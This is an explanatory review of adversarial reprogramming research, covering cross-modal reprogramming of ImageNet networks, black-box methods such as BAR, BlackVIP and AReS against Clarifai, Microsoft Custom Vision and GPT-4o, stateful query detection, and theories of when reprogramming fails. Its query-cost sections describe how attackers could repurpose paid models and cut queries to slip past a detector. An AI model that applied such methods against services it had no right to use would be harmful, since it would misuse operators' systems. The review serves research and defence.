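In *Cross-modal Adversarial Reprogramming*, Neekhara, Hussain and colleagues (2021) made ImageNet classifiers process text and DNA. Their program assigns each token a learned square of coloured pixels. To submit a text, the attacker lays out its tokens' squares in order, row by row, in an image 384 pixels wide. With squares 16 pixels wide, the image holds 576 tokens, and the attacker cuts off anything longer. The same word always gets the same square, so only the image network can combine information from neighbouring words.

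The team described this as the first reprogramming across types of data. Proca, Banburski and Poggio had tried the other direction in *Cross-Domain Adversarial Reprogramming of a Recurrent Neural Network*, turning a recurrent text classifier into an image classifier, but their conference abstract gives no accuracy figures.

Programs for DNA tasks are very small because DNA has only four letters. The program assigns each letter a square of 16 by 16 pixels in three colours, which is 768 numbers, so all four letters take 3,072. Word-based tasks require 768 numbers for every word in the vocabulary.

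Ten ImageNet labels represented each answer in the new task. The team chose them by giving the network a blank image, ranking the labels by score, and assigning the top ones to the answers in turn. An answer's score was the highest among its ten labels, so using the finished program required only the network's top label, although training it required white-box access.

Two of the six new tasks were to judge whether Yelp reviews and film reviews were positive. Two more were to sort news stories into 4 topics and Wikipedia abstracts into 14. The last two were to find splice junctions in DNA, which are the boundaries between the parts of a gene that cells keep and the parts they cut out, and to predict whether a stretch of DNA wraps around a protein called H3.

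The table gives percentage accuracy for three convolutional networks. For the "No image network" column, the team averaged the learned squares of all the tokens in a text and trained a single linear layer to turn the average into an answer. The last column gives the accuracy of a bidirectional LSTM trained from scratch.

| New task | No image network | ResNet-50 | Inception V3 | EfficientNet-B4 | LSTM from scratch |
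|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews | 89.86 | 93.29 | 89.19 | 93.47 | 95.94 |
| Film reviews | 87.75 | 85.60 | 80.67 | 87.26 | 89.43 |
| News topics | 91.39 | 89.88 | 89.78 | 90.46 | 91.45 |
| Wikipedia topics | 97.01 | 96.31 | 95.70 | 96.77 | 97.78 |
| Splice junctions | 50.41 | 94.48 | 95.10 | 92.04 | 93.26 |
| H3 | 75.12 | 78.16 | 80.29 | 80.16 | 86.84 |

On film reviews, news and Wikipedia topics, the method with no image network was more accurate than all three image networks. A review or news story can usually be classified from its choice of words, and averaging the squares preserves that information.

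The team also reprogrammed a Vision Transformer, a network that cuts an image into squares and processes them as a sequence, much as a language model processes words. It scored highest of the four on five of the six tasks. On the two topic tasks, however, its scores of 91.59% and 97.62% were less than a point above those of the method with no image network.

The results on splice junctions are weaker evidence that the image network contributes than they appear to be. Accuracy rose from 50% to as much as 95%, above the LSTM, but the task depends on the order of the letters. The method with no image network uses averaging, which discards order, so it could not have done well. A linear layer applied to the whole image, with each letter still in its place, would have been a stricter comparison. An Inception V3 with random weights reached 91.2% on splice junctions, so most of that network's success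 did not depend on what it had learned from photographs. On H3, the best of the three convolutional networks was only 1.4 points better than a simple classifier based on counts of short letter sequences.

In one of two harder conditions, the team hid the squares in an ordinary photograph, changing each pixel value by at most a tenth of its range. The three convolutional networks lost less than a point on splice junctions, where the program had to make only four letters distinguishable, but 8 to 12 points on Yelp reviews.

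They then limited the attacker to the probabilities of a few ImageNet labels, fewer than the new task had answers. A trained linear layer turned these probabilities into scores for the answers. With three labels, the Vision Transformer still sorted Wikipedia abstracts into 14 topics with 96.3% accuracy. This is possible because three probabilities can take many different combinations of values. Contrary to Chen's condition, the new task can therefore have more labels than the model if the service returns probabilities and the attacker trains an output layer.

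For a sequence of 500 tokens, looking up and arranging the squares took 7.9 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, compared with 161.5 milliseconds for running the LSTM. The first figure leaves out the image network, which does most of the computation. An attacker who is stealing that computation can ignore it, but a customer would have to pay for it.

### A program that rewrites the whole input

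In their survey of reprogramming and prompting, Ye and colleagues distinguish adding a learned pattern to an input, joining learned elements onto it, and passing the whole input through a learned function. Vocabulary remapping is the third kind. It replaces every letter of "Ryoo" before the input reaches the question classifier, whereas the ImageNet experiments left the handwritten digit unaltered inside its frame.

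An attacker who uses such a program must control the entire input and convert every token before submitting it, so someone who can only insert a sentence into a document that another person will submit cannot use one. WARP and AutoPrompt, two later methods for language models, instead keep the original text and add learned tokens to it.

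## Commercial image services reprogrammed through queries alone

An attacker with only black-box access to a commercial service has to train the program from the service's replies. The number of queries this takes depends on how much information each reply contains.

### Training on right and wrong answers

In *Adversarial Reprogramming of Text Classification Neural Networks*, the later version of their paper on vocabulary remapping, Neekhara, Hussain and colleagues (2018) trained the program using only the labels the classifier returned. The program chooses words at random, which lets the REINFORCE algorithm learn by trial and error which words work.

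The attacker submits a rewritten text and records a reward of +1 if the returned label stands for the right answer and −1 if it doesn't. Training adjusts the table $\theta$ to raise the expected reward $J$, whose gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[r(t,s)\sum_i \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(s_i \mid t)\right].$$

Here $t$ is the original text, $s$ the rewritten one, $r$ the reward, and $\pi_\theta(s_i \mid t)$ the probability that the program gave to the $i$-th word it drew. The classifier's gradient does not appear, so the attacker needs only the derivatives of the program's own probabilities. The attacker estimates the expectation by averaging over a batch of texts. The update makes all the words just drawn more likely in the same context if the answer was right, and less likely if it was wrong.

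Every word in a text gets the same reward. If only one word out of six decided the label, the other five become more likely too, and such errors average out only over many texts. The team found that training needed careful tuning. For the film-review classifier, they limited the program to the 1,000 most frequent of 10,000 words. The attacker also has to know the classifier's vocabulary, which a service may not publish.

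Across 15 combinations of network and task, these programs reached 68.6% to 95.0% accuracy. Each was 1.75 to 26.7 percentage points less accurate than the white-box program for the same combination. The lowest and highest accuracies both came from surname classifiers reprogrammed to sort questions, the lowest with an LSTM and the highest with a bidirectional LSTM. Three of the 15 programs did worse than the team's one-layer classifier, which used no frozen network. The team used its own frozen classifiers, so these experiments only simulated an attack on a service.

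### Estimating a gradient from scores

Tsai and colleagues assumed a service that returns a confidence score for every label, so the attacker can measure how a slight change to the border affects the loss. Their method, black-box adversarial reprogramming (BAR), keeps the 2018 arrangement of a picture inside a trained border but replaces the true gradient with an estimate:

$$g_j = b\,\frac{f(W+\beta U_j)-f(W)}{\beta}\,U_j, \qquad \bar g = \frac{1}{q}\sum_{j=1}^{q} g_j.$$

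$W$ holds the program's $d$ numbers, and $f(W)$ is the loss. $U_j$ is a random direction of length 1, $\beta$ is a small step, set to 0.01, and $b$ is a scaling factor, set to $d$. The fraction measures how fast the loss rises as the program moves along $U_j$. The attacker repeats the measurement for $q$ random directions and averages the results.

Suppose the program has only two numbers and its loss is 0.80. The attacker moves it by 0.01 in the direction (0.6, 0.8), and the loss rises to 0.81. The slope is 0.01/0.01 = 1, so $g_1$ = 2 × 1 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6). A move of the same length from the same starting point in the direction (0.8, −0.6) lowers the loss to 0.78, so the slope is −2 and $g_2$ = 2 × (−2) × (0.8, −0.6) = (−3.2, 2.4). The average of $g_1$ and $g_2$ is (−1, 2), so to lower the loss, the attacker should increase the first number and decrease the second by twice as much.

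This estimate is exact when the loss changes at a constant rate, because two perpendicular directions cover every possible change to a two-number program. A real border has far more numbers than an attacker can test. The border around a 200-pixel-wide picture in a 299-pixel-wide input has about 148,000, and Tsai and colleagues used 25 directions per step for one of their tasks. The estimate contains only the part of the gradient that lies along those 25 directions, on average about 25/148,000 of its squared length, so it is nearly perpendicular to the true gradient. Training can still make progress because the small useful part consistently lowers the loss, while the errors differ from step to step and partly cancel.

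### Counting the queries

For each step, the attacker submits every picture in the batch once with the current program and once with each of the $q$ altered programs. The total is therefore

$$\text{queries} = \text{iterations} \times \text{batch size} \times (q+1).$$

With BAR's batches of 20 pictures and $q = 25$, one step takes 520 queries, and one pass over 930 training pictures takes 24,180 queries. Increasing $q$ improves the estimate but raises the bill. In the team's tests on a ResNet-50, accuracy was low at $q = 15$, rose as $q$ increased, and then levelled off.

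### Several labels for one answer

BAR also changed the output mapping. *Multi-label mapping* assigns a group of original labels to each answer in the new task, and the answer's score is the average of those labels' scores. If "tench", "goldfish" and "hammerhead" are assigned to autism and have scores of 0.30, 0.12 and 0.03, the score for autism is 0.15. Larger groups generally gave higher accuracy.

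The attacker can assign the network's labels to classes at random or use *frequency mapping*, which is similar to the ResNet-18 blogger's method for CIFAR-10. The attacker first counts how often the network gives each label to pictures from each class, without a trained program. Starting with the most frequent label, the attacker then assigns each one to the class that received it most often, until every class has its quota. On ResNet-50, frequency mapping was 3 to 5 points more accurate than random assignment. Later methods replace these groups of labels with weights that connect every label to every class.

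Tsai and colleagues also replaced the usual loss with the focal loss, which gives less weight to examples the model already classifies confidently. This added another 3 to 5 points to BAR's accuracy but made little difference to white-box reprogramming.

### Three medical tasks

The team first tested BAR on ImageNet classifiers they could run themselves, but used only the classifiers' outputs. The autism data came from 503 people with autism and 531 without. Each person's image was a chart of correlations between brain regions, computed from functional MRI scans. The other tasks were grading diabetic eye disease on a five-point scale from retinal photographs and sorting skin lesions into seven types.

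The table gives percentage accuracy. The fine-tuned networks started from the same ImageNet weights that the programs used, and those in the "From scratch" column started from random weights.

| New task | Network | From scratch | Fine-tuned | Black-box program | White-box program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autism | ResNet-50 | 51.6 | 52.9 | 70.3 | 73.0 |
| Autism | Inception V3 | 50.2 | 52.1 | 70.1 | 72.3 |
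| Eye disease | ResNet-50 | 73.4 | 76.6 | 79.3 | 80.5 |
| Eye disease | Inception V3 | 72.1 | 74.2 | 74.3 | 76.4 |
| Eye disease | DenseNet-121 | 67.2 | 71.3 | 72.3 | 75.2 |
| Skin lesions | ResNet-50 | 72.1 | 76.9 | 81.7 | 82.1 |
| Skin lesions | Inception V3 | 70.9 | 68.6 | 80.2 | 82.0 |
| Skin lesions | DenseNet-121 | 70.2 | 68.9 | 78.3 | 80.8 |

Losing access to the gradients lowered accuracy by at most 3 percentage points. The advantage over fine-tuning is harder to interpret, especially on autism, where it is 17 to 18 points. Answering "no autism" every time would be correct for 51.4% of these people, so the fine-tuned networks had learned almost nothing. The team fine-tuned every layer for 50 passes over about 930 pictures, with one low learning rate for all tasks and no data augmentation (altered copies of the training pictures). A network with millions of adjustable weights can easily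 fail when trained this way. The result shows that BAR beat one weak attempt at fine-tuning.

Methods designed for autism scans are a better comparison for BAR. Tsai and colleagues cite two, with accuracies of 65.4% and 69.4%. BAR's 70.3% is less than a percentage point above the better one, and with only 1,034 people, a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

The skin-lesion baselines may also be weak. About 70% of the original images showed one type of lesion. The team balanced the training set, but if the test set kept the original proportions, a classifier that always chose the most common type would score about as well as most of the networks trained from scratch or fine-tuned.

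Zheng, Feng and colleagues repeated the eye and skin experiments in *Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming* (2022), using their own programs for AlexNet, ResNet-50 and Inception V3. Black-box programs were 0.3 to 5.8 points less accurate than white-box ones. The gap was widest when training pictures were fewest, although BAR was meant for scarce data.

### Clarifai and Microsoft

Tsai and colleagues then reprogrammed models on two live services. Clarifai offered a moderation model with five labels ("safe", "gore", "drugs", "explicit nudity" and "suggestive nudity") and another that classified images only as safe for work or not. Customers could see the scores but had no information about the models or their training data. The team also had Microsoft Custom Vision train a model on 43 kinds of German traffic sign, then reprogrammed it without access to its weights.

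They used 930 people's scans for training and 104 for testing. To save queries, they assigned labels to answers at random. The table shows the results for all three Microsoft settings and, for each Clarifai task, the results with the most directions tried.

| Original task | New task | Directions ($q$) | Queries | Accuracy (%) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarifai, safe for work | Autism | 25 | 24,000 | 65.70 | $23.20 |
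| Clarifai, moderation | Autism | 25 | 23,800 | 67.32 | $23.04 |
| Clarifai, moderation | Eye disease | 25 | 26,400 | 72.75 | $31.68 |
| Microsoft, traffic signs | Autism | 1 | 1,860 | 48.15 | $3.72 |
| Microsoft, traffic signs | Autism | 5 | 5,580 | 62.34 | $11.16 |
| Microsoft, traffic signs | Autism | 10 | 10,230 | 67.80 | $20.46 |

The paper's text gives 69.15% for the last result, not the 67.80% in its table, and does not explain the difference.

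Guessing gives an accuracy of about 51% on the autism task. With 104 test cases, an accuracy near 67% has a margin of error of about ±9 points, so the programs very probably did better than guessing. The differences between the services, and between 67.80% and 69.15%, are too small to be meaningful. The Microsoft query counts equal 930 × ($q$ + 1), or one pass over the training pictures. Those programs therefore had fewer than 50 training steps, and more steps might have improved their accuracy.

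In terms of access, this is much closer to the 2018 captcha story than anything Elsayed and colleagues tried. For about $23, a customer made a nudity and gore filter sort brain scans through the same interface everyone else uses. But it was a poor way to get a useful classifier. The better of the published autism methods reached 69.4% without using anyone's service. The eye-disease result was slightly below the 73.4% of a ResNet-50 trained from scratch, though that network had twice as many training pictures. Custom Vision trains models on customers' labelled pictures, so the team could have uploaded the scans and trained an autism classifier directly. They also paid the normal price for every query, so it is hard to call the result theft.

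### Near-identical queries can give the attacker away

Training through queries exposes the attacker to the model's owner, who would not see training on a downloaded copy. To estimate one gradient, the attacker submits the same picture dozens of times with slightly different borders, which ordinary customers have no reason to do.

Zheng and colleagues tested a detector that stores each account's queries. A small network converts every image into 256 numbers, and the detector compares each new query with the 50 most similar stored ones. If the average distance to those 50 is below a threshold, it blocks the account. The team set the threshold so that about 0.1% of ordinary ImageNet pictures would trigger it. They estimated that attackers would need about 800 to 2,300 accounts to make 43,680 to 134,400 queries.

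Those query counts look too low. The highest equals 56 queries for each of the 2,400 test pictures in the eye-disease task. By the formula above, the ten passes over 3,000 training pictures that the paper describes would take 1.68 million queries, which would cost more than $1,600 at Clarifai's 2020 rates.

An attacker can spend less on queries by first training a program on a downloaded network, using exact gradients, and then using queries only to adapt it to the target. In the skin-lesion task, a program first trained on ResNet-50 reached 78.7% on AlexNet after 4,680 reported queries, compared with 79.4% for one trained only on AlexNet with 43,680. The detector would still have blocked the attacker 78 times, but Zheng and colleagues gave it unlimited memory and did not test an attacker trying to evade it.

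*BlackVIP* (Oh, Hwang and colleagues, 2023) found BAR's gradient estimator inaccurate in practice and uses a different one. It changes all the program's numbers at once, submits the picture once with the change added and once with it subtracted, and compares the two losses, so each estimate takes two queries however many numbers the program has. It also replaces the fixed border with a small network that produces a different pattern for each picture, which cuts the values to train from about 69,000 to 9,000. *ZIP* (2025), which tunes prompts for models that handle both images and text, reports better results than earlier black-box methods with far fewer queries.

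### AReS: one query per training picture

In April 2026, Zhang and colleagues proposed dropping zeroth-order optimisation altogether. Their method, AReS, uses the service only at the start:

1. The user submits each training picture to the service once and stores the scores it returns.
2. On their own computer, the user takes a freely available image network, freezes it, and trains a new final layer to reproduce the service's scores. The authors call this step "priming".
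3. The user freezes that layer too and trains a border for the local model with true gradients.
4. The local model classifies all new pictures, so the service receives no further queries.

The service's labels do not have to relate to the new task. Given a photograph of a flower, an ImageNet service returns scores for 1,000 object labels, and the local model learns to imitate those scores. An output mapping then connects the labels to kinds of flower.

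The main test on paid services was sorting satellite photographs into ten kinds of land use, with 16 training pictures per class. Zhang and colleagues ran it on Clarifai, OpenAI's GPT-4o and the open model LLaVA. GPT-4o and LLaVA answer in words, so the team listed the classes and asked for a confidence between 0 and 1 for each. The "Zero-shot" row gives the accuracy obtained from that request with no training. Costs include classifying 8,100 test pictures.

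| Method | LLaVA accuracy (%) | GPT-4o accuracy (%) | GPT-4o cost | Clarifai accuracy (%) | Clarifai cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 40.1 | 59.4 | $14.60 | – | – |
| BAR | 34.1 | 59.1 | $72.20 | 68.1 | $48.10 |
| BlackVIP | 39.4 | 60.1 | $101.00 | 72.1 | $67.30 |
| AReS | 73.1 | 87.2 | $0.30 | 83.2 | $0.20 |

Zeroth-order training achieved almost nothing on GPT-4o, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the model's robustness. In one of their examples, GPT-4o's written reasoning mentions that a flower picture has been altered, but the model still identifies the flower's main features. If the border doesn't affect the model's output, changing it doesn't change the loss, and the attacker has nothing from which to estimate a gradient. The way the team obtained the scores may also have contributed, because a confidence written out as text can stay exactly the same when a few pixels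 change, which makes the estimated gradient zero.

The comparison has other limits. Judging by the prices, BAR had about 32,000 training queries on each paid service, compared with roughly one million on LLaVA, and BlackVIP had about 48,000, compared with roughly ten million. More queries might have helped on Clarifai, where both methods clearly learned something. They did not help on LLaVA, even though a border trained with LLaVA's true gradients reached 91.3%, which shows that a working border existed and the query-based methods failed to find one. The study tested GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, but not OpenAI's later models.

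### What AReS reprograms

AReS collects 160 sets of scores from the service, uses them to train a layer on the user's own frozen model, and then reprograms that local model. The service isn't needed to process new inputs, which removes the original motive of stealing its owner's computing time. The owner may still object that the user has copied some of the service's abilities. Zhang and colleagues distinguish AReS from ordinary distillation, which trains a small model to do a larger one's job, because the copied layer in AReS only prepares the local model for a different job.

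An experiment with the image-and-text model CLIP in place of the service shows more clearly how much the service contributes. On the satellite photographs, AReS reached 85.7%, while training both a border and a final layer on the local network, without any queries, reached 80.1%. The service therefore added 5.6 points to what the user could achieve with their own network and labelled pictures. When the service returned only its top label, AReS fell to 70.7%, well below the result without queries.

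The local model also limits what AReS can do. Across ten image datasets with CLIP as the service, AReS averaged 65.4% accuracy, compared with 62.9% for BlackVIP, and used about 20,000 queries instead of 754 million. But it scored only 43.2% at recognizing car models, where CLIP scored 65.2% without further training. On such tasks, the user would do better to keep paying for the service.

Zhang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting in the Dark*, describe a way to train a border cheaply while the service continues to answer every query. Their method, BETA, submits each picture once, averages the service's scores with those of a small local model, and computes the gradient through the local model only. On low-contrast photographs, it raised the accuracy of a Clarifai model by 5.2 points for about 40 cents, whereas a zeroth-order method cost more than $100 for a similar gain. BETA's border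 helps the service recognize the same objects in poor pictures, so the task doesn't change. AReS does perform a new task, but without the service.

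## A digit-reading network that could not be reprogrammed

In *Why Adversarial Reprogramming Works, When It Fails*, Zheng, Feng and colleagues (2021) tried to make a network trained on handwritten Chinese digits read the Arabic digits in MNIST. It got only 19.1% of them right, compared with 10% for guessing. The network had seemed an easier target than an ImageNet classifier, which is trained on photographs but can be made to read handwritten digits with the right border.

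CWNet is a small network with four convolutional layers, two fully connected layers of 200 units each, and a ten-label output layer. Tuning the training settings did not help, so the team studied how the loss responds to changes in the program, looking for a general explanation of why reprogramming succeeds or fails. An older argument about linear models, which a program can affect in only one way, makes their explanation easier to judge.

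### Why a linear model is not enough

Elsayed and colleagues considered a linear model that receives the new task's input $x$ and the program $\theta$ side by side. Its score is

$$s = v_x \cdot x + v_\theta \cdot \theta,$$

where $v_x$ and $v_\theta$ are the model's frozen weights. The second term is the same for every input, so changing the program raises or lowers all the scores by the same amount.

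Suppose $x$ and $\theta$ are single numbers, with $v_x = 2$ and $v_\theta = 3$, so the score is $2x + 3\theta$. A positive score means "yes". Without a program ($\theta = 0$), the inputs 1 and 4 score 2 and 8, so both get "yes". With $\theta = -1$ they score −1 and 5, so an attacker can get "no" for 1 and "yes" for 4. With $\theta = -3$ they score −7 and −1, so both get "no". No program can produce "yes" for 1 and "no" for 4, because 4 always scores 6 higher than 1.

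A nonlinear model does not have this limit. Many networks use a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Take the score

$$s = \max(0,\, x+\theta) - \max(0,\, 2x-\theta).$$

With $\theta = 10$, the second part is zero for both inputs, so 1 scores 11 and 4 scores 14. With $\theta = -10$, the first part is zero, so 1 scores −12 and 4 scores −18. The program has reversed the ranking by switching off one part of the model and switching on the other. Another constant could then put the dividing line between the two scores.

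This need for nonlinearity sets reprogramming apart from ordinary adversarial examples. Elsayed and colleagues note that an attacker can compute ordinary adversarial examples well enough by treating the network as linear.

### How far one program can lower the loss

Zheng and colleagues nevertheless based their explanation on a linear approximation. They started from a blank program and asked how much changing it would change the loss if the loss kept responding at its initial rate.

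Let $g_i$ be the gradient of the loss on picture $i$ with respect to the program's pixels, and let $g$ be the average of these gradients over all $n$ training pictures. For a program $\delta$, the average loss is approximately

$$L(\delta) \approx L(0) + \delta \cdot g.$$

Every entry of $\delta$ must lie between −1 and 1. The best choice is therefore −1 wherever the entry of $g$ is positive and 1 wherever it is negative. If $g = (0.3, -0.2)$, the best program is $(-1, 1)$, and it lowers the loss by 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5. In general,

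$$L(0) - L(\delta^\star) \approx \sum_j |g_j| = \lVert g \rVert_1.$$

The sum on the right is the $\ell_1$ norm of the average gradient. It has more terms when the program has more pixels. It also depends on how well the gradients of different pictures agree, because positive and negative entries cancel in the average.

To measure the agreement, Zheng and colleagues define *gradient alignment*:

$$r = \frac{\lVert g \rVert_1}{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \lVert g_i \rVert_1}.$$

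The denominator is the average reduction in loss if each picture could have its own program. The numerator is the reduction from one program shared by all the pictures. So $r$ is the fraction of the possible reduction that a single shared program achieves, and it runs from 0 to 1.

In the paper's example, two pictures have the gradients (0, 0, 1) and (1, 0, 0). Their average is (0.5, 0, 0.5), which has an $\ell_1$ norm of 1. Each gradient also has a norm of 1, so $r = 1$. The shared program works as well as a separate program for each picture because each picture needs a change to a different pixel.

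The paper also claims, wrongly, that perpendicular gradients are enough to make $r$ equal 1. The gradients (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular and each has a norm of 2, but their average, (1, 0), has a norm of 1, so $r = 0.5$. $r$ equals 1 only if no pixel has a positive gradient for one picture and a negative gradient for another. Identical gradients also meet this condition, so $r$ cannot distinguish pictures that need the same change from pictures that need different but compatible ones.

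### Fourteen tasks

The team tested the explanation on 14 combinations of network, original task and new task. They trained each program on 5,000 pictures and tested it on 1,000, with a fixed one-to-one table of labels. For the ImageNet networks they used only the first ten of the 1,000 labels, so every network chose among ten.

The table shows nine of the ten tasks they list for trained networks. Their four untrained networks reached between 9% and 29%. All figures are percentages, and "before" and "after" refer to training the program.

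| Network trained on | New task | Network | Accuracy | Alignment before | Alignment after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Chinese digits | EfficientNet | 98.1 | 18.4 | 21.1 |
| ImageNet | Chinese digits | AlexNet | 97.2 | 19.3 | 19.4 |
| ImageNet | MNIST digits | EfficientNet | 90.6 | 17.5 | 20.3 |
| ImageNet | MNIST digits | AlexNet | 90.1 | 29.0 | 18.8 |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | AlexNet | 46.0 | 13.6 | 11.3 |
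| MNIST digits | Chinese digits | AlexNet | 49.1 | 14.5 | 9.1 |
| MNIST digits | Chinese digits | CWNet | 45.3 | 16.4 | 13.6 |
| Chinese digits | MNIST digits | AlexNet | 21.8 | 92.1 | 5.3 |
| Chinese digits | MNIST digits | CWNet | 19.1 | 92.8 | 4.8 |

Similarity between the tasks did not predict success. Networks trained on photographs classified both kinds of digit well, while networks trained on one kind of digit classified the other badly. AlexNet trained on photographs also did worse on the small photographs of CIFAR-10 than on digits. Before the team trained a program, each network gave the desired label to between 2.5% and 14.3% of pictures placed on a blank background. These rates were close to guessing, both where reprogramming later succeeded and where it failed. Later tests by Li and colleagues are consistent with this, since a trained program helped more with traffic signs and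 house numbers than with most everyday photographs.

Across the 14 tasks, alignment after training correlated with accuracy at 0.98. Alignment before training did not correlate significantly with accuracy in the statistical sense, mainly because of the two networks trained on Chinese digits. These networks had by far the highest alignment before training, about 92%, but their programs failed.

The correlation of 0.98 between alignment and accuracy comes mostly from the gaps between three groups of results, with accuracies of at least 90%, near 50% and below 30%. Within a group, alignment predicts accuracy poorly. For example, on the task of reading Chinese digits after training on MNIST, CWNet had higher alignment than AlexNet but lower accuracy.

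### The effect of program size

If the entries of the average gradient are similar in size, a program with more pixels can lower the loss further. Zheng and colleagues tested this on the ImageNet networks by shrinking the program from 224 pixels across to 128 and then 64.

As the program shrank, AlexNet's accuracy on MNIST fell from 90.1% to 84.6% and then 76.5%, and EfficientNet's fell from 90.6% to 84.0% and then 70.6%. Accuracy on Chinese digits fell less, and both networks still classified at least 88% of them correctly with the smallest program. Around a digit 28 pixels wide, the largest program has about 49,400 pixels and the smallest about 3,300. Cutting the program to a fifteenth of its size lowered AlexNet's MNIST accuracy by less than 14 percentage points. The team concludes that program size matters much less than alignment.

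These results also weaken the case for alignment as a general measure. With the smallest program, AlexNet's alignment after training was 7.2%, but it read 76.5% of MNIST digits correctly. CWNet, trained on MNIST and reprogrammed to read Chinese digits, had nearly twice that alignment but only 45.3% accuracy. A given value of $r$ can go with very different accuracies when program size varies.

### Lowering the loss without changing the function

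The first-order model estimates how far a program can lower the loss, but a lower loss does not always mean more correct answers. Suppose a network reads every digit as a three, giving that label a probability of 99.1% and each of the other nine labels 0.1%. If all ten digits are equally common, the average loss is 6.2. A program could make the network give every label 10%, whatever the digit. The loss would fall to 2.3, but accuracy would stay at 10%, the same as chance.

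A similar effect probably explains the 92% alignment in the two failures. Zheng and colleagues report that before training, the networks gave most of the new pictures the same one or few labels, and they consider the gradients at that stage uninformative. If a network wrongly labels many different digits "three", lowering the score for "three" reduces the loss on all of them, so their gradients have a large part in common and $r$ is high. But a program that lowers this score for every picture does not help the network distinguish a four from a nine.

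This also explains how a first-order model can be consistent with the argument about linear models. Zheng and colleagues approximate the loss separately around each picture, without assuming that the network itself is linear. In a nonlinear network, the same change to the border can affect two pictures differently. Reprogramming depends on those differences, but $\lVert g \rVert_1$ does not capture them because it is computed from only the average gradient. They add that the approximation may hold even for large programs if the classifier is linear or nearly so, but Elsayed and colleagues showed that a program cannot change how a linear classifier processes its input.

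*Model Reprogramming Demystified* (Chung, Fan and colleagues, 2025) offers a rival explanation that does account for these differences. It uses the *neural tangent kernel*, a table with one entry for every pair of training examples. To compute an entry, one takes the gradient of the model's output (not its loss) with respect to the values being trained, once for each example in the pair, then multiplies the two gradients element by element and adds up the products. The table's eigenvalues measure how readily training can change different combinations of the outputs.

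In the linear example above, the output changes by 3 for each unit of $\theta$, whatever the input. All four entries of the table for the inputs 1 and 4 are therefore 3 × 3 = 9, and its eigenvalues are 18 and 0. The eigenvalue of 18 corresponds to moving both scores together. Moving them apart has an eigenvalue of 0, so training cannot change the gap between the scores.

Chung and colleagues prove an upper limit on the training error that contains the factor $\sigma/(\sigma+\lambda_{\min})$, where $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest eigenvalue and $\sigma$ is a positive constant set in training. A large $\lambda_{\min}$ guarantees a small training error, but if $\lambda_{\min}$ is zero, the factor is 1 and there is no such guarantee. Under further assumptions, they show that $\lambda_{\min}$ rises with the corresponding eigenvalue of the original model, which would explain why better original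 models tend to give better results.

Their theory fits the linear argument better than alignment does, because it predicts better reprogramming when a program can move the examples' outputs independently. However, it assumes an extremely wide network, a squared-error loss, and a linear output mapping trained along with the program. Because of the last assumption, it does not describe the fixed table in Zheng and colleagues' experiments.

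### Predicting success before training

Englert and Lazić (2022), in *Adversarial Reprogramming Revisited*, object that alignment is of little use for predicting accuracy. They call the correlation between the two unsurprising, and it appears only after the program has been trained, when anyone can measure the accuracy directly.

One reason to agree with them is that the gradient of the loss is close to zero on pictures the network classifies correctly and confidently, so the pictures it still gets wrong dominate the calculation of $r$. Suppose $m$ pictures have gradients of similar size that are unrelated to each other. Their positive and negative entries partly cancel, and $r$ is roughly $1/\sqrt{m}$. With 100 such pictures, $r$ is about 10%. If the program gets the network to classify 96 of them correctly and confidently, $r$ rises to about 50%, although the gradients of the remaining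 four are no more alike than before. High alignment after training may therefore be partly a result of success, and a correlation across 14 tasks cannot show whether alignment causes success or results from it.

Tsao, Hsiung and colleagues (2024), in *When Does Visual Prompting Outperform Linear Probing for Vision-Language Models?*, used a similar first-order calculation before training, but to answer a narrower question. They wanted to know whether a learned program would beat linear probing, which trains only a new final layer. Their method works in three steps:

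1. It computes gradients on about 1,000 pictures and builds a rough program from their signs, setting each pixel to one end of its range.
2. It estimates how well a linear layer could predict the right answers from the frozen network's internal features, once with the rough program and once without it.
3. It recommends the learned program if the first estimate is higher, and linear probing otherwise.

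Across five networks, this version made the right recommendation for 7 to 11 of 12 datasets. On one dataset of satellite photographs, it took 27 seconds, compared with 2,370 seconds for linear probing itself.

A program can work poorly even when the recommendation to use it was correct. If a program reaches 30% accuracy and a final layer reaches 25%, Tsao and colleagues would count both the comparison and the forecast as successes for their method. An attacker or developer who wants to know whether CWNet will learn to read MNIST needs an estimate of the accuracy itself. In their 2025 survey, Ye and colleagues still listed predicting whether a given model can take on a given task as an open problem.

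### Rich training data and simple new tasks

Zheng and colleagues interpret their results to mean that reprogramming works best when the new task is simple and the network computes a complicated function. A large network trained on a large and varied dataset has many different responses that a program can use. By this account, CWNet failed because it is small and had learned something simple, and AlexNet did poorly on CIFAR-10 because the new task was hard.

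AlexNet's failure after training on Chinese digits needs another explanation because AlexNet is a much larger network. The team suggests that when a large network trains on a small, simple dataset, many of its layers end up doing nearly the same thing, so the function it computes stays simple. They base this on earlier studies of deep networks, not on their own measurements. Englert and Lazić later proved that training a two-layer network on certain easily separated data can make reprogramming fail.

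The two versions of AlexNet provide the best evidence for this interpretation, because they share a design. The one trained on ImageNet classified 90.1% of the MNIST digits correctly, and the one trained on Chinese digits classified 21.8% correctly. The training data clearly mattered, but the datasets differ in several ways. ImageNet has about 1.2 million training pictures and 1,000 labels, while the Chinese set has 7,000 pictures and ten labels.

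The blank area around the digits may also have mattered. The team padded small pictures with zeros to a width of 224 pixels, so a Chinese digit 64 pixels wide fills about 8% of the input, and the border around it is always blank during training. The program mostly occupies that border, where an ImageNet network has been trained on varied photographs. Training the digit networks on digits enlarged to fill the input would have shown whether this was the obstacle.

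The failures also do not rule out that a better way of reading the outputs would have worked. In their 2026 theory, Ye and colleagues divide the error that remains even with unlimited examples into two parts. One arises when the model's labels no longer contain the information needed for the new task, and the other when the output mapping is too restricted to use the information they do contain. Zheng and colleagues argue that a better table would have helped with at most three of the ten digits, because the networks gave nearly all the pictures the same few labels. That argument considers only the top label before the program was trained, so the full set of ten scores may still have contained enough information to tell the digits apart.

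## Untrained networks, and what theory says about the limits

A network with random weights has learned nothing about photographs, questions or digits. If a program can still make such a network perform a new task, reprogramming doesn't depend on what the network has learned.

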